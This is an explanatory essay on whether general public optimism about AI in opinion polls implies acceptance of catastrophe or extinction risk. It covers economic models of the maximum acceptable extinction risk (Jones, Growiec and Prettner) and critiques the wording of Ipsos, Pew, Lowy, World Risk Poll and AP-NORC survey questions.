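# Does general optimism about AI imply acceptance of catastrophe risk?

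## What polls measure and what accepting a catastrophe risk means

Pollsters now regularly ask people in different countries about artificial intelligence (AI), typically whether it does more good than harm or whether it makes them excited or nervous, and then compare countries by the answers. A separate debate, mostly among AI researchers, company heads and economists, concerns the chance that advanced AI causes a global disaster, in the worst case killing everyone. When most people in a country think AI does more good than harm, it is easy to infer that the people of that country accept its dangers.

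Hardly anyone says outright that optimism about AI implies accepting a risk of catastrophe, but public arguments often suggest it. Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, reports a conversation at the World Economic Forum in Davos in which David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", cited the gap between China and the United States in the share of people who see AI as more beneficial than harmful. Sacks also warned that a "fit of pessimism" and a mass of state laws could make America lose its lead. A listener could easily take the comparison to mean that the Chinese public accepts a chance of disaster, though Sacks did not claim this. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, treats a similar poll answer as a national outlook and suggests several reasons for it, including stronger legal safeguards.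 If Chinese respondents are optimistic because they believe the law keeps AI safe, then they think the danger is small, and their optimism does not show how much danger they would accept.

### Benefits, perceived risk, feelings and the risk cutoff

Inferring acceptance of catastrophe risk from general optimism about AI confuses four things. Expected benefits are what a person thinks AI will bring, such as new medicines or higher incomes. Perceived risk is the probability the person gives to a catastrophe, whether or not they would accept it. Feelings, such as excitement or nervousness, may follow from either of these beliefs or from neither. The risk cutoff is the largest probability of catastrophe the person would accept in return for a stated benefit. The cutoff is a preference, not a forecast, so it can stay the same when the person learns that a catastrophe is ten times more likely than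 they had thought, though the risk may now exceed it.

Suppose a woman with a worn-out hip has agreed to an operation. She looks forward to walking without pain, and if a nurse asks whether the operation will do her more good than harm, she says yes. Then the surgeon tells her that one patient in twenty dies during surgery, and she decides not to have it. She is still just as hopeful about what the operation could do for her hip, but a 5% risk of death is more than she will accept to fix it. A man with a failing heart valve may be terrified of his operation and still consent at the same 5% risk, because he expects to die within the year without it.

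The woman's first yes did give some information about her cutoff. If she had weighed the risk at all, her cutoff must be above the risk she believed in at the time. But she believed that risk was close to zero, so her answer rules out few cutoffs. The same limit applies to the inference about AI. Even if people who call AI beneficial have already considered its dangers and found them worth bearing, their answer shows only that their cutoff is above whatever probability they had in mind. For someone who has never thought extinction possible, that probability is zero.

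Health researchers measure the cutoff directly and call it the maximum acceptable risk. Simons, Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives*, asked 289 parents, siblings and children of arthritis patients to imagine that they had a 60% chance of developing the disease within two years and that a treatment would cut it to 20%. The researchers raised or lowered the risk of one side effect at a time until the participant changed their choice. For that benefit, participants would accept on average a 29% risk of mild side effects, but only a 0.85% risk of a serious and possibly irreversible one. The options for the serious side effect stopped at 0.1%, so that average is an extrapolation and its second decimal means little. Participants answered separate questions about how likely they thought they were to get the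 disease and how harmful they believed medicines to be.

Patients with the same illness can differ sharply in how much risk of death they will accept. In *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, a study of people with the blood cancer multiple myeloma, one group would accept up to an 8% chance of dying from the treatment in return for two more years without a relapse, provided that it brought no risk of hospitalisation for severe side effects and only minor limits on daily life. Another group tended to prefer whichever option had the lowest risk of death. The surgeon's 5% would have been acceptable to only some of these patients, and asking how hopeful they felt could easily have missed the difference.

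People also keep these judgements apart when they rate technologies for society as a whole. In *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016), 75 Americans judged 30 activities and technologies, some rating the benefits and the rest rating the risks. All of them then said whether the present risk of each was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to become. Surgery ranked second for benefit, behind electric power, yet participants said on average that it should be about three times safer. Handguns ranked highest for risk and well below average for benefit, but participants on average put the acceptable risk close to its current level.

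Across the thirty items, perceived benefit did not predict the level of risk that participants found acceptable. The 1978 study that Fox-Glassman and Weber were repeating had found a weak correlation between the two. Their sample is small and some of the averages are odd (skiing would have to become seven to twelve times safer), so the loss of the correlation may be noise. But even the 1978 correlation is a problem for inferring acceptance of risk from perceived benefit, because it leaves most of the variation in acceptable risk unexplained. In the model that Fox-Glassman and Weber use, willingness to take a risk depends not only on the return a person perceives, but also on the risk they perceive and how heavily they weigh one against the other.

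### Questions and what they are good for

Social scientists use the word "construct" for a characteristic, such as trust, that they cannot observe directly and have to measure through questions. A question has construct validity if it measures what it is used to measure. The same question can therefore be valid for one use and not for another. Bathroom scales, for example, are a valid measure of weight but a poor measure of height, even though tall people tend to weigh more.

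*What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a Centre for the Governance of AI review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), found that most constructs in general AI surveys had undergone little testing for validity or reliability. Dreksler and colleagues also warn that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. Of the questions in the 189 opinion surveys they examined, 88% concerned thoughts and beliefs, 7% behaviour and 4% feelings.

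The main distinction for inferring acceptance of catastrophe risk is between optimism items and tradeoff items. An optimism item is a poll question about whether AI is good, beneficial or exciting, with no stated risk to accept. In a tradeoff item, respondents choose between a benefit of AI and a lower risk, such as having powerful AI soon or having it later with less danger. A numerical tradeoff item also states the probability of catastrophe as a number, as in "Would you accept a 1% chance of human extinction in return for a cure for cancer?" The Australian survey SARA includes items of this kind. An answer to one such item shows only whether the respondent's cutoff is above or below the stated number, as with the surgeon's 5% and the woman with the hip.

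Interviewers for the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, ask whether AI is good or bad for humanity. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed the answers from 24 country samples and found that the strongest predictor of a favourable answer was general optimism about science and technology. This suggests that the answers reflect an outlook on progress more than a judgement about a specific danger. "Acceptance" of AI is also ambiguous, and the paper cites earlier work that separates willingness to use AI oneself, willingness to hand decisions over to it, and belief that its spread is good for society. A person could accept AI in all three ways and still refuse a 1% chance of extinction.

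A high score for benefits also does not imply a low score for risks. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) measured the two separately in nine countries because they need not be opposite ends of one scale. A respondent could agree both that AI will help humanity deal with existential threats and that unchecked AI could become one.

### Why other people's cutoffs matter

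The woman with the hip decides for herself, and the risk of dying is hers. With AI, the people who decide can also put others at risk. Jungherr and colleagues describe the United States and China as central sites of frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems, while the technology that reaches the European countries in their study often originates elsewhere. If a system from California or Hangzhou caused human extinction, it would kill people in Lagos and Lima who had no part in the decision to build it. Anyone who wants to argue that those people consent has little to cite except opinion polls, so a claim about what another population accepts matters.

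The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1994) that nobody should judge a risk without considering the benefits of the technology that creates it and the views of everyone it may affect. If optimism items measured the risk cutoff, governments and companies could easily meet the second demand with existing polls. If the items don't measure it, a developer who cites those polls is claiming consent that nobody gave. A campaigner who assumes that a nervous public refuses the risk makes the same mistake in the other direction, because nervous people may have high cutoffs, like the man with the heart valve.

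*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, concluded that accepting a risk always means choosing between alternatives, so no single all-purpose number can express "acceptable risk" for a society. Better polling would not remove this difficulty. Someone might accept a 1% chance of extinction if the only alternative were a world without advanced AI, but reject it if waiting ten years would bring the same benefits with a tenth of the danger. A cutoff means little without a stated benefit and alternative. Even a well-measured national average would include people who would accept no risk at all.

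### Catastrophe, extinction and the experts' estimates

It also matters which disaster the question names. A catastrophe is a disaster on the scale of societies or the world, and extinction is the death of every human. Most catastrophes would leave survivors who could benefit from any cures and growth AI had brought, but extinction would leave nobody to benefit. The same person may so have quite different cutoffs for the two. Surveys often blur them or draw the line elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, the questionnaire for a survey of American adults, defines a "global risk" as an event that could have a significant negative impact on at least 10% of the world's population. A severe pandemic would meet that definition, and a worldwide depression might too.

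Experts are not much more careful. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, was asked about "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity, and gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". A year later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed this figure alongside the 10% to 20% chance of human extinction given by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field. The two figures may well be estimates of different events.

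Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe usually range from about 2% to 25%. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) gives that range for AI researchers and company heads, and 2% to 12% by 2100 for forecasters with proven records in prediction tournaments. Some well-known figures fall far outside it. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks such an end much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton says that anybody who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". So although the estimates are poor evidence of how large the danger is, they are good evidence that some of the people closest to the work take it seriously. If none of them did, a risk cutoff for AI would be of only academic interest.

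Many of these people are optimists too. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said the underlying risk of doom scenarios was "actually pretty high", but he was optimistic and expected humanity to rally as the danger grew, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found the same combination. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. A researcher who answers 5% is stating a perceived risk. Whether 5% is too much depends on what AI would bring in return and how much people value it, a comparison economists have tried to quantify.

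## How to calculate the extinction risk that benefits would justify

Some people can simply name their risk cutoff. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at the AI company OpenAI, did so in *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 blog post. Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the largest probability of an existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and admitted to one that "might be as high as 0.02". Some readers took the 2% for an estimate of the danger. In a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson replied that the first post had given no such estimate, and then put the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction at about 2%. The first number is a risk cutoff and the second is a perceived risk, so it is a coincidence that they are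 equal.

Few people can readily say how much extinction risk AI's benefits would justify. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calculated a figure from how much people value income and how much they value staying alive. His calculation is in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper that appeared in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

### The formula

Suppose that AI, if all goes well, permanently speeds up economic growth, but that at its launch there is a single chance, δ, that it kills everyone. Let V₀ be the value of the future without AI, and V_AI the value of the future with AI, provided that nothing goes wrong. Jones sets the value of being dead at zero. Launching AI is then worth (1 − δ) × V_AI, and people should do it as long as that is more than V₀. The cutoff is the risk at which the two options are equally good:

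risk cutoff = 1 − V₀ / V_AI

If AI would make the future 25% more valuable, the cutoff is 1 − 1/1.25, or 20%. If it would double the value of the future, the cutoff is 50%. A person calculates the cutoff without using their perceived risk, then compares the two.

Assigning death a value of zero is only a choice of scale, like setting the freezing point of water at zero. But life must then be worth more than zero, and the extinction risk that the benefits would justify depends heavily on how much more.

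### The inputs

Jones values each future by adding up all the years to come, counting later years for less. Jones assumes that consumption per person grows by 2% a year without AI, as it has in the United States for the past 150 years, and by 10% a year with AI. Jones calls 10% extraordinarily rapid and chose it to give AI the benefit of the doubt. The death rate is assumed to be 1% a year at every age, which makes life expectancy 100 years. People are also assumed to be impatient, valuing each year 1% less than the one before merely because it is further off. The chance of dying and impatience both reduce the value of future years, so the two rates add up to 2%. At that rate, an endless run of identical years is worth 50 times as much as one year now.

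Economists estimate the value of a year of life from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, roughly the figure American policymakers use. Spread over the 40 more years a 40-year-old might live, that is $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. It can be worth more than one year's consumption because the last few thousand dollars a person spends buy the things they need least, while losing the year would mean losing everything in it.

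The last input is the curvature of utility, γ, which is how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them at γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), a quarter as much at γ = 2 and an eighth as much at γ = 3. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption improves a year of life by the same amount, so there is no limit to how good a year can get. There is a limit when γ is above 1. If a year at today's American consumption is worth 6, no amount of consumption can make a year worth more than 7 at γ = 2, or more than 6.5 at γ = 3, which is only about 8% better than today.

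The ceiling may not be fixed. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (2024), a post explaining and extending Jones's paper for the effective altruism movement, reports an objection from the economist Philip Trammell. Someone with unlimited wealth today can live better than someone with unlimited wealth could a thousand years ago, because they can buy medicines and machines that did not exist then. If AI leads to more such inventions, the ceiling rises and the formula understates the benefit.

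### Jones's results

Jones starts with a simpler version, in which people can leave AI on for as long as they like. Each year of use makes them 10% richer and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Another year is worth it while the 10% gain exceeds 1% of the value of a year of life, so they should stop once the value of a year of life has risen from 6 years' consumption to 10. Under log utility this takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a total extinction risk of 33%. At γ = 2 they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. At γ = 3 the risk is 2%.

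The 33% total risk that people should run depends on the assumption that AI carries a 1% risk a year, a figure that Jones describes as "completely made up". At 2% a year, they should never switch AI on, even under log utility, because the expected loss is 2% of six years' consumption, or 12% of a year's consumption, which is more than the 10% gain.

The fuller version has the single risk and the permanent choice described above, and it gives a true cutoff. With 10% growth, the cutoff is 35% when γ is 1.01 (almost logarithmic utility), 4.9% when γ is 2 and 1.9% when γ is 3. In the slides for a later talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones summarizes the results for γ = 2 or 3 as "2% or less". That fits the paper's 1.9% for γ = 3, but its 4.9% for γ = 2 is more than twice as high.

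Even faster growth hardly raises the cutoff once γ is 2 or more. If AI brought a "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite at once, Jones finds that the cutoff would rise only to 7.1% at γ = 2 and 2.6% at γ = 3. In Stanford GSB Insights' *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (2024), Jones says of ordinary 10% growth, "We're all going to be as rich as Bill Gates". Past that point, more money adds little. But under log utility (γ = 1), infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, and notes that much of economics works with γ above 1.

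Longer life has a much larger effect. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the cutoffs for 10% growth rise to 57%, 29% and 26.5%. The ceiling on the benefit from extra income does not apply to extra years. Jones says that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", meaning that a person can give up some chance of surviving this year for a better chance of surviving later ones.

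Houlden explains with a short calculation why the last two figures are so close to 25%. With 1% impatience and a 1% death rate, a person's future is worth 50 years at full value. Halving the death rate to 0.5% raises this to 66.7 years. If more income would barely improve the quality of each year, the cutoff is about 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%.

### A worked example

Anyone can redo the calculation with other inputs. Set today's consumption at 1, and let v be the value of a year of life, r the sum of impatience and the death rate, and g the growth rate. For log utility, the value of a future is

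V = v/r + g/r²

and for γ above 1 it is

V = [v + 1/(γ − 1)]/r − 1/[(γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)]

Suppose γ = 2, a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption, and r = 0.02. Without AI, growth is 2% and the future is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325. With AI, growth is 10% and the future is worth 350 − 1/0.12 ≈ 341.7. The cutoff for extinction risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7 ≈ 4.9%.

The future would be worth 350 if people lived at the ceiling from the first day. Growing towards the ceiling at 2% a year instead reduces that value by 25. Faster growth can recover at most that 25, so no forecast about incomes can raise this person's cutoff above 25/350, or 7.1%.

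The table extends the example to other benefits, using new calculations with Jones's formula. The results match Jones's figures wherever the two overlap, except for small differences in the first column, where Jones used γ = 1.01.

| What AI brings | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% instead of 2% | 36.4% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Growth of 20% instead of 2% | 56.3% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
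| Half the death rate, growth still 2% | 28.4% | 25.8% | 25.4% |
| Half the death rate and growth of 10% | 58.6% | 29.0% | 26.5% |

At γ = 3, someone who comes to expect 20% growth from AI rather than 10% has become far more optimistic, but their cutoff rises by only 0.3 percentage points. Much more modest hopes for medicine raise the cutoff more. If AI brings 10% growth and also lowers the death rate by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, the cutoff rises from 1.9% to 6.8%.

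Expecting AI to lengthen lives also makes the cutoff less sensitive to γ, the hardest input to measure. Raising γ from 1 to 3 lowers the cutoff from 36% to 2% if AI only raises incomes, but the cutoff stays between 25% and 28% if AI only halves the death rate.

So two people with identical preferences could both say that AI will do enormous good, but one could have a cutoff thirteen times as high as the other's because one is thinking of medicine and the other of incomes. A question about benefits in general doesn't distinguish between the two.

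The cutoff also depends on a person's own prospects. The man with the failing heart valve accepted a 5% risk because his prospects without the operation were poor. Someone whose death rate is already 5% a year, and who expects AI to halve it and bring 10% growth, has a cutoff of about 44% even at γ = 3. The cutoff falls as the value a person places on a year of life rises. At γ = 2, with 10% growth and no medical gains, it is about 9% for someone who values a year of life at three years' consumption and about 3% for someone who values it at twelve. This will matter for comparing countries, since the value of a year of life tends to rise with income.

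### Why another model gives 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use almost the same formula and get much lower cutoffs. They imagine a planner who decides for all humanity. In their main case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The planner should then launch AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028%; the probability is 0.0028.) At γ = 2, the cutoff is about 1 in 87,000.

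Most of the difference between Growiec and Prettner's results and Jones's comes from the value of life, so the difference is weak evidence that cautious people should refuse almost any risk. Jones takes that value from American data. Growiec and Prettner set the value of a year of life to zero at the minimum consumption a person needs to survive, and measure today's consumption as a multiple of that minimum. Their published results imply a multiple of about 47,000. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, or about $17 million for an average American, compared with the $250,000 that Jones uses. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption and every other input stays the same, the cutoff in their main case is about 16%.

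The 0.28% is therefore poor evidence of how much risk people would accept. Growiec and Prettner urge caution about their results, noting that γ in such models describes how people spread their consumption over time, and that nobody knows how closely this matches people's attitude to human extinction. They consider values of γ from 0.7 to 2, which cover the reasonable estimates for ordinary economic choices, and over that range their model's cutoff falls from near certainty to near zero. They also suspect that the political leaders and company heads who will probably make the decision are much less averse to this risk than the average person.

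### Paying to remove a risk

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI safe. Under log utility, with the same discount rate and growth, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With the same preferences, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 45% if the only alternative were a world without AI.

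These answers are consistent because the planner compares risky AI with no AI to find the cutoff, and with safe AI to find the payment. Similarly, the man with the heart valve may accept a 5% risk of dying in surgery and still pay most of his savings for a surgeon who would lower the risk to 1%.

Giving up 87.5% of consumption is also less of a sacrifice than it sounds. It leaves people with an eighth of what they would have had, but at 30% growth a year, consumption multiplies by eight in about seven years. The planner is in effect agreeing to reach each later level of consumption about seven years late, though the first of those years would be very poor.

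In the 2025 talk, Jones uses a simpler calculation that also produces large sums. If a life is worth $10 million, then avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that amount is about 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

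How much people should spend also depends on whether spending would reduce the risk. Jones ran ten million simulations, with the starting risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and a wide range of assumptions about how much spending could reduce it. For people who care only about themselves, the best amount to spend averaged about 8% of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little.

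Someone who wants governments to spend heavily on AI safety may therefore have a high or low risk cutoff. We can infer that they think AI poses a risk that money can reduce, but not what they would do if the risk could not be reduced.

### People who are not yet born

Jones's model includes births, so it accounts for the later generations that extinction would prevent from existing as well as the people it would kill. Strictly, the 1% for impatience is the planner's discount rate minus the birth rate, so the same arithmetic can describe one person's lifetime or a population that new people keep joining. How much weight to give the distant future remains an open question.

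Jones tests this by lowering that 1% to −0.45%, which makes later generations count for much more. For an AI that brings infinite consumption but no medical gains, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% at γ = 3. It falls because ordinary growth would eventually make later generations rich anyway, so they would gain little from AI but lose everything if humanity went extinct. As the weight on the future approaches its maximum, the cutoff approaches zero.

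If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future has the opposite effect, and the cutoff rises above 90% even at γ = 3. This is mostly because Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts every additional person as a gain. When Jones instead fixes the number of births each year and doubles lifespans, the cutoff is 50%. Anyone who doubts that creating more people is a benefit in itself therefore has no reason to accept the 90% cutoff.

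Some philosophers would count only people who already exist when weighing the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by Nick Bostrom, takes that view and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough, so they are in a similar position to the man with the heart valve.

Another difficulty is that Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual faces a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse, which would lower their cutoffs. Growiec and Prettner give a possible reason: a family or a species can survive the deaths of individuals by having children, but nothing makes up for the death of everyone at once. A cutoff calculated from what people pay for seat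 belts and smoke alarms would not account for this additional loss.

Houlden extends the version of the model where people choose how long to leave AI on. In Jones's original, the economy stops growing when AI is off. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. With nearly logarithmic utility and a 1% extinction risk a year, this shortens the best running time from 37 years to 15 and lowers the total risk that people should accept from about 31% to 14%.

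Houlden also asks whether people should wait before launching AI if safety research during the pause lowers the annual risk by 10% or 20% a year. The more weight the planner gives the future, the longer the best pause. The post originally reported that a pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction explaining that the code had found the best pause among similar ones instead of the best overall. The corrected code favours waiting in more cases. The old table is still in the post, so anyone who quotes it will understate the case for a pause.

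The option to wait can lower the cutoff a great deal, even for people who care only about their own lifetimes. With the worked example's inputs and 10% growth from AI, launching now beats never launching if the risk is below 4.9% at γ = 2, or below 36% under log utility. But if a ten-year delay would reduce the risk to a tenth of its present level, and growth stays at 2% in the meantime, launching now beats waiting only if the present risk is below about 1.8% at γ = 2, or about 7% under log utility.

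## How to read the standard poll questions on AI

A poll question could help estimate a person's risk cutoff in two ways. It could measure an input to Jones's model, such as the size of the benefit, or it could show whether the risk the respondent perceives is above or below their cutoff. How well it does either depends on which AI the question refers to (today's products or far more capable systems), who gets the benefit, which harms count, and whether the respondent has to give anything up.

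### Benefits against drawbacks

The market research company Ipsos runs the AI Monitor, a yearly online survey in about thirty countries. It asks people how far they agree that products and services using artificial intelligence "have more benefits than drawbacks". In 2025, 59% agreed, according to *Public Opinion*, a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The chapter presents this figure under a heading about rising "AI optimism".

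That label is broader than the Ipsos question, which is about products and services people can use now, such as chatbots and translation apps. Ipsos does not specify who benefits, but a respondent thinking of products will probably think of the people who use them. "Drawbacks" suggests wrong answers, subscription fees or lost privacy, and few people would use the word for the death of every human. Respondents can also agree without having to give up a product, a year of progress or any degree of safety.

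The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG asked people in 47 countries whether the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30% of Australians said they do, the lowest share of any country surveyed. "Risks" is a more serious word than "drawbacks", but the study describes everyday outcomes. The benefits include spending less time on mundane tasks, and the negative outcomes include inaccurate results, misinformation and less human interaction.

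Gillespie and colleagues also measured acceptance, and found that 49% of the Australians in the study accept the use of AI in society. Only 30% think the benefits outweigh the risks, so at least 19% must accept AI without holding that view. Some of them may see the benefits and risks as even. Others may accept AI because it is already there and they have to live with it. "Acceptance" here is an attitude to AI that people already have around them, and it doesn't measure their risk cutoff, the largest danger they would agree to.

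The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, words its question more carefully. It tells Australians that AI use is becoming more widespread in the world, then asks whether the potential benefits outweigh the potential risks to society, or the other way round. In 2026, 64% chose the risks and 34% the benefits, according to Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). Because the question says "potential", respondents can count dangers that have not yet appeared, including extinction, and because it says "society", they know whose gains and losses to consider. But the question names no particular danger. In its comments on the result, the institute gives job losses and security threats such as deepfakes as examples of risks.

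The answer options can matter as much as the wording. Lowy offers no middle answer, so Australians who thought the two sides were even had to choose one or skip the question. A Bentley University-Gallup survey of Americans did offer one, and Gallup (2026) reports that 52% chose it, saying that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Another 39% said it does more harm than good, which leaves 9% for more good than harm. The gap between this 9% and Lowy's 34% mostly reflects the missing middle option, so it doesn't show that Australians are almost four times as positive as Americans.

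Roser (2026) compared five recent American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. The share of positive answers depended on the wording and on whether people could choose a middle answer, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that more Americans are negative than positive about AI, but much less safe to rely on any single percentage.

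### Excited, nervous or concerned

Ipsos also asks whether products and services using AI make people excited and, separately, whether they make them nervous. In 2025, 52% said they were nervous. Of the same respondents, 59% saw more benefits than drawbacks, so at least one in ten must have given both answers. These items don't record the reason for the feeling, so an illustrator who is nervous about losing commissions and an engineer who is nervous about human extinction give the same answer.

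The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asks people whether the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally concerned and excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). The phrase "daily life" directs people's attention to phones, offices and schools rather than the laboratories where a catastrophe might begin.

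Pew's latest international survey covers 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on employment. In the country results listed by the Russian news agency АПН in *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), 53% of Australians, 52% of Brazilians and 50% of Canadians were mainly concerned about AI. Excitement led only in Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh.

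Even in those countries, the lead is weak evidence of enthusiasm. In Bangladesh, just 10% were mainly excited, and they still outnumbered the mainly concerned, so at least 80% must have chosen the middle answer or given none. In South Korea, the mainly excited also outnumbered the mainly concerned, with 21%, yet 76% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, tied with Australia for the highest share in the survey. South Koreans were also the most likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor. If people can expect such bad economic effects and still be more often excited than concerned, then Pew's question does not reliably measure even the benefits people expect, let alone the risk they would accept.

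A different question about feelings can produce the opposite headline. Five days after Pew published its results, Gallup released a 37-country poll in which optimism outweighed concern, according to *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026). Positive feelings led in 34 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026).

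### Help or harm over twenty years

The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, looks further ahead. It asks whether artificial intelligence will "mostly help or mostly harm" people in the respondent's country in the next 20 years, as worded in the foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*. The foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* gives the most recent figures, from 2021. Of 125,000 people in 121 countries, 39% said mostly help, 28% said mostly harm, and the remaining third gave neither answer.

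Twenty years is long enough to include systems far more capable than today's, so this question comes closer than the Ipsos or Pew items to the AI in the economic models. But respondents have to imagine those systems. In the 2019 poll, interviewers described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions", according to The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks*. A person could apply that description to a warehouse robot or a superintelligence. Dreksler and colleagues list the varied and shifting meaning of "AI" among the main difficulties in studying public opinion about it. The difficulty grows with the time span. For example, people who answered in 2021 had never used ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022.

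The question is also the only one of the set that limits the benefit to a single country. A woman in Lesotho might think AI will make the world much richer, but that the profits will go to California and her neighbours will lose their call-centre jobs. She should then answer "mostly harm", even if she thinks AI is perfectly safe. This could partly explain why the World Risk Poll found the most wariness in lower-income countries, whereas Pew found in 2026 that concern was especially widespread in high-income ones. The two surveys are five years apart and cover different countries, so the wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

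Answers to the help-or-harm question also vary with people's general outlook. Among Americans for whom religion is not an important part of daily life, 43% said AI would mostly help, compared with 25% of more religious Americans. We can't tell from these answers whether the two groups differ in how likely they think a disaster is, how much they expect to gain, or only how they feel about machines that make decisions.

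### Too fast, about right or too slow

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Another 27% answered "about right", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

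Of the standard questions, this one comes closest to a tradeoff, because it is about developing the technology rather than about its products, and "too fast" implies a preference for having some of it later. But AP-NORC does not tell respondents how much later, what they would miss in the meantime, or how much safer the delay would make them. Different harms could also lead people to answer "too fast". Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press for the Fortune article, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *Terminator*, a film in which robots kill people.

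Even when extinction is the reason for a "too fast" answer, we can't infer the person's cutoff from it, because the question compares AI now with AI later, while the cutoff in the economic model compares AI with no AI at all. The person with log utility in the earlier example would accept a risk of up to 36% if the alternative were never having AI, but only about 7% if a ten-year delay would cut the risk by 90%. If they put the present risk at 10%, they should say that development is too fast but still choose today's AI over a world that never gets it.

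Conversely, someone who puts the risk at 10% but thinks a delay would not reduce it has little reason to want one, and may answer "about right". The 64% and the 27% could therefore include people with the same preferences and the same perceived risk who disagree only about whether safety research works.

### Matching the questions to the model

The table lists the four features of each question and the part of the economic model closest to what the question measures.

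| Question | Which AI | Whose benefit | Which harms | Anything given up | Closest part of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos: more benefits than drawbacks | Current products and services | Unstated, probably users | "Drawbacks" of any kind | No | Size of the benefit, less ordinary drawbacks |
| Ipsos: excited; nervous | Current products and services | Unstated | Any | No | None |
| Pew: more concerned or more excited | AI in daily life | Unstated | Any | No | None |
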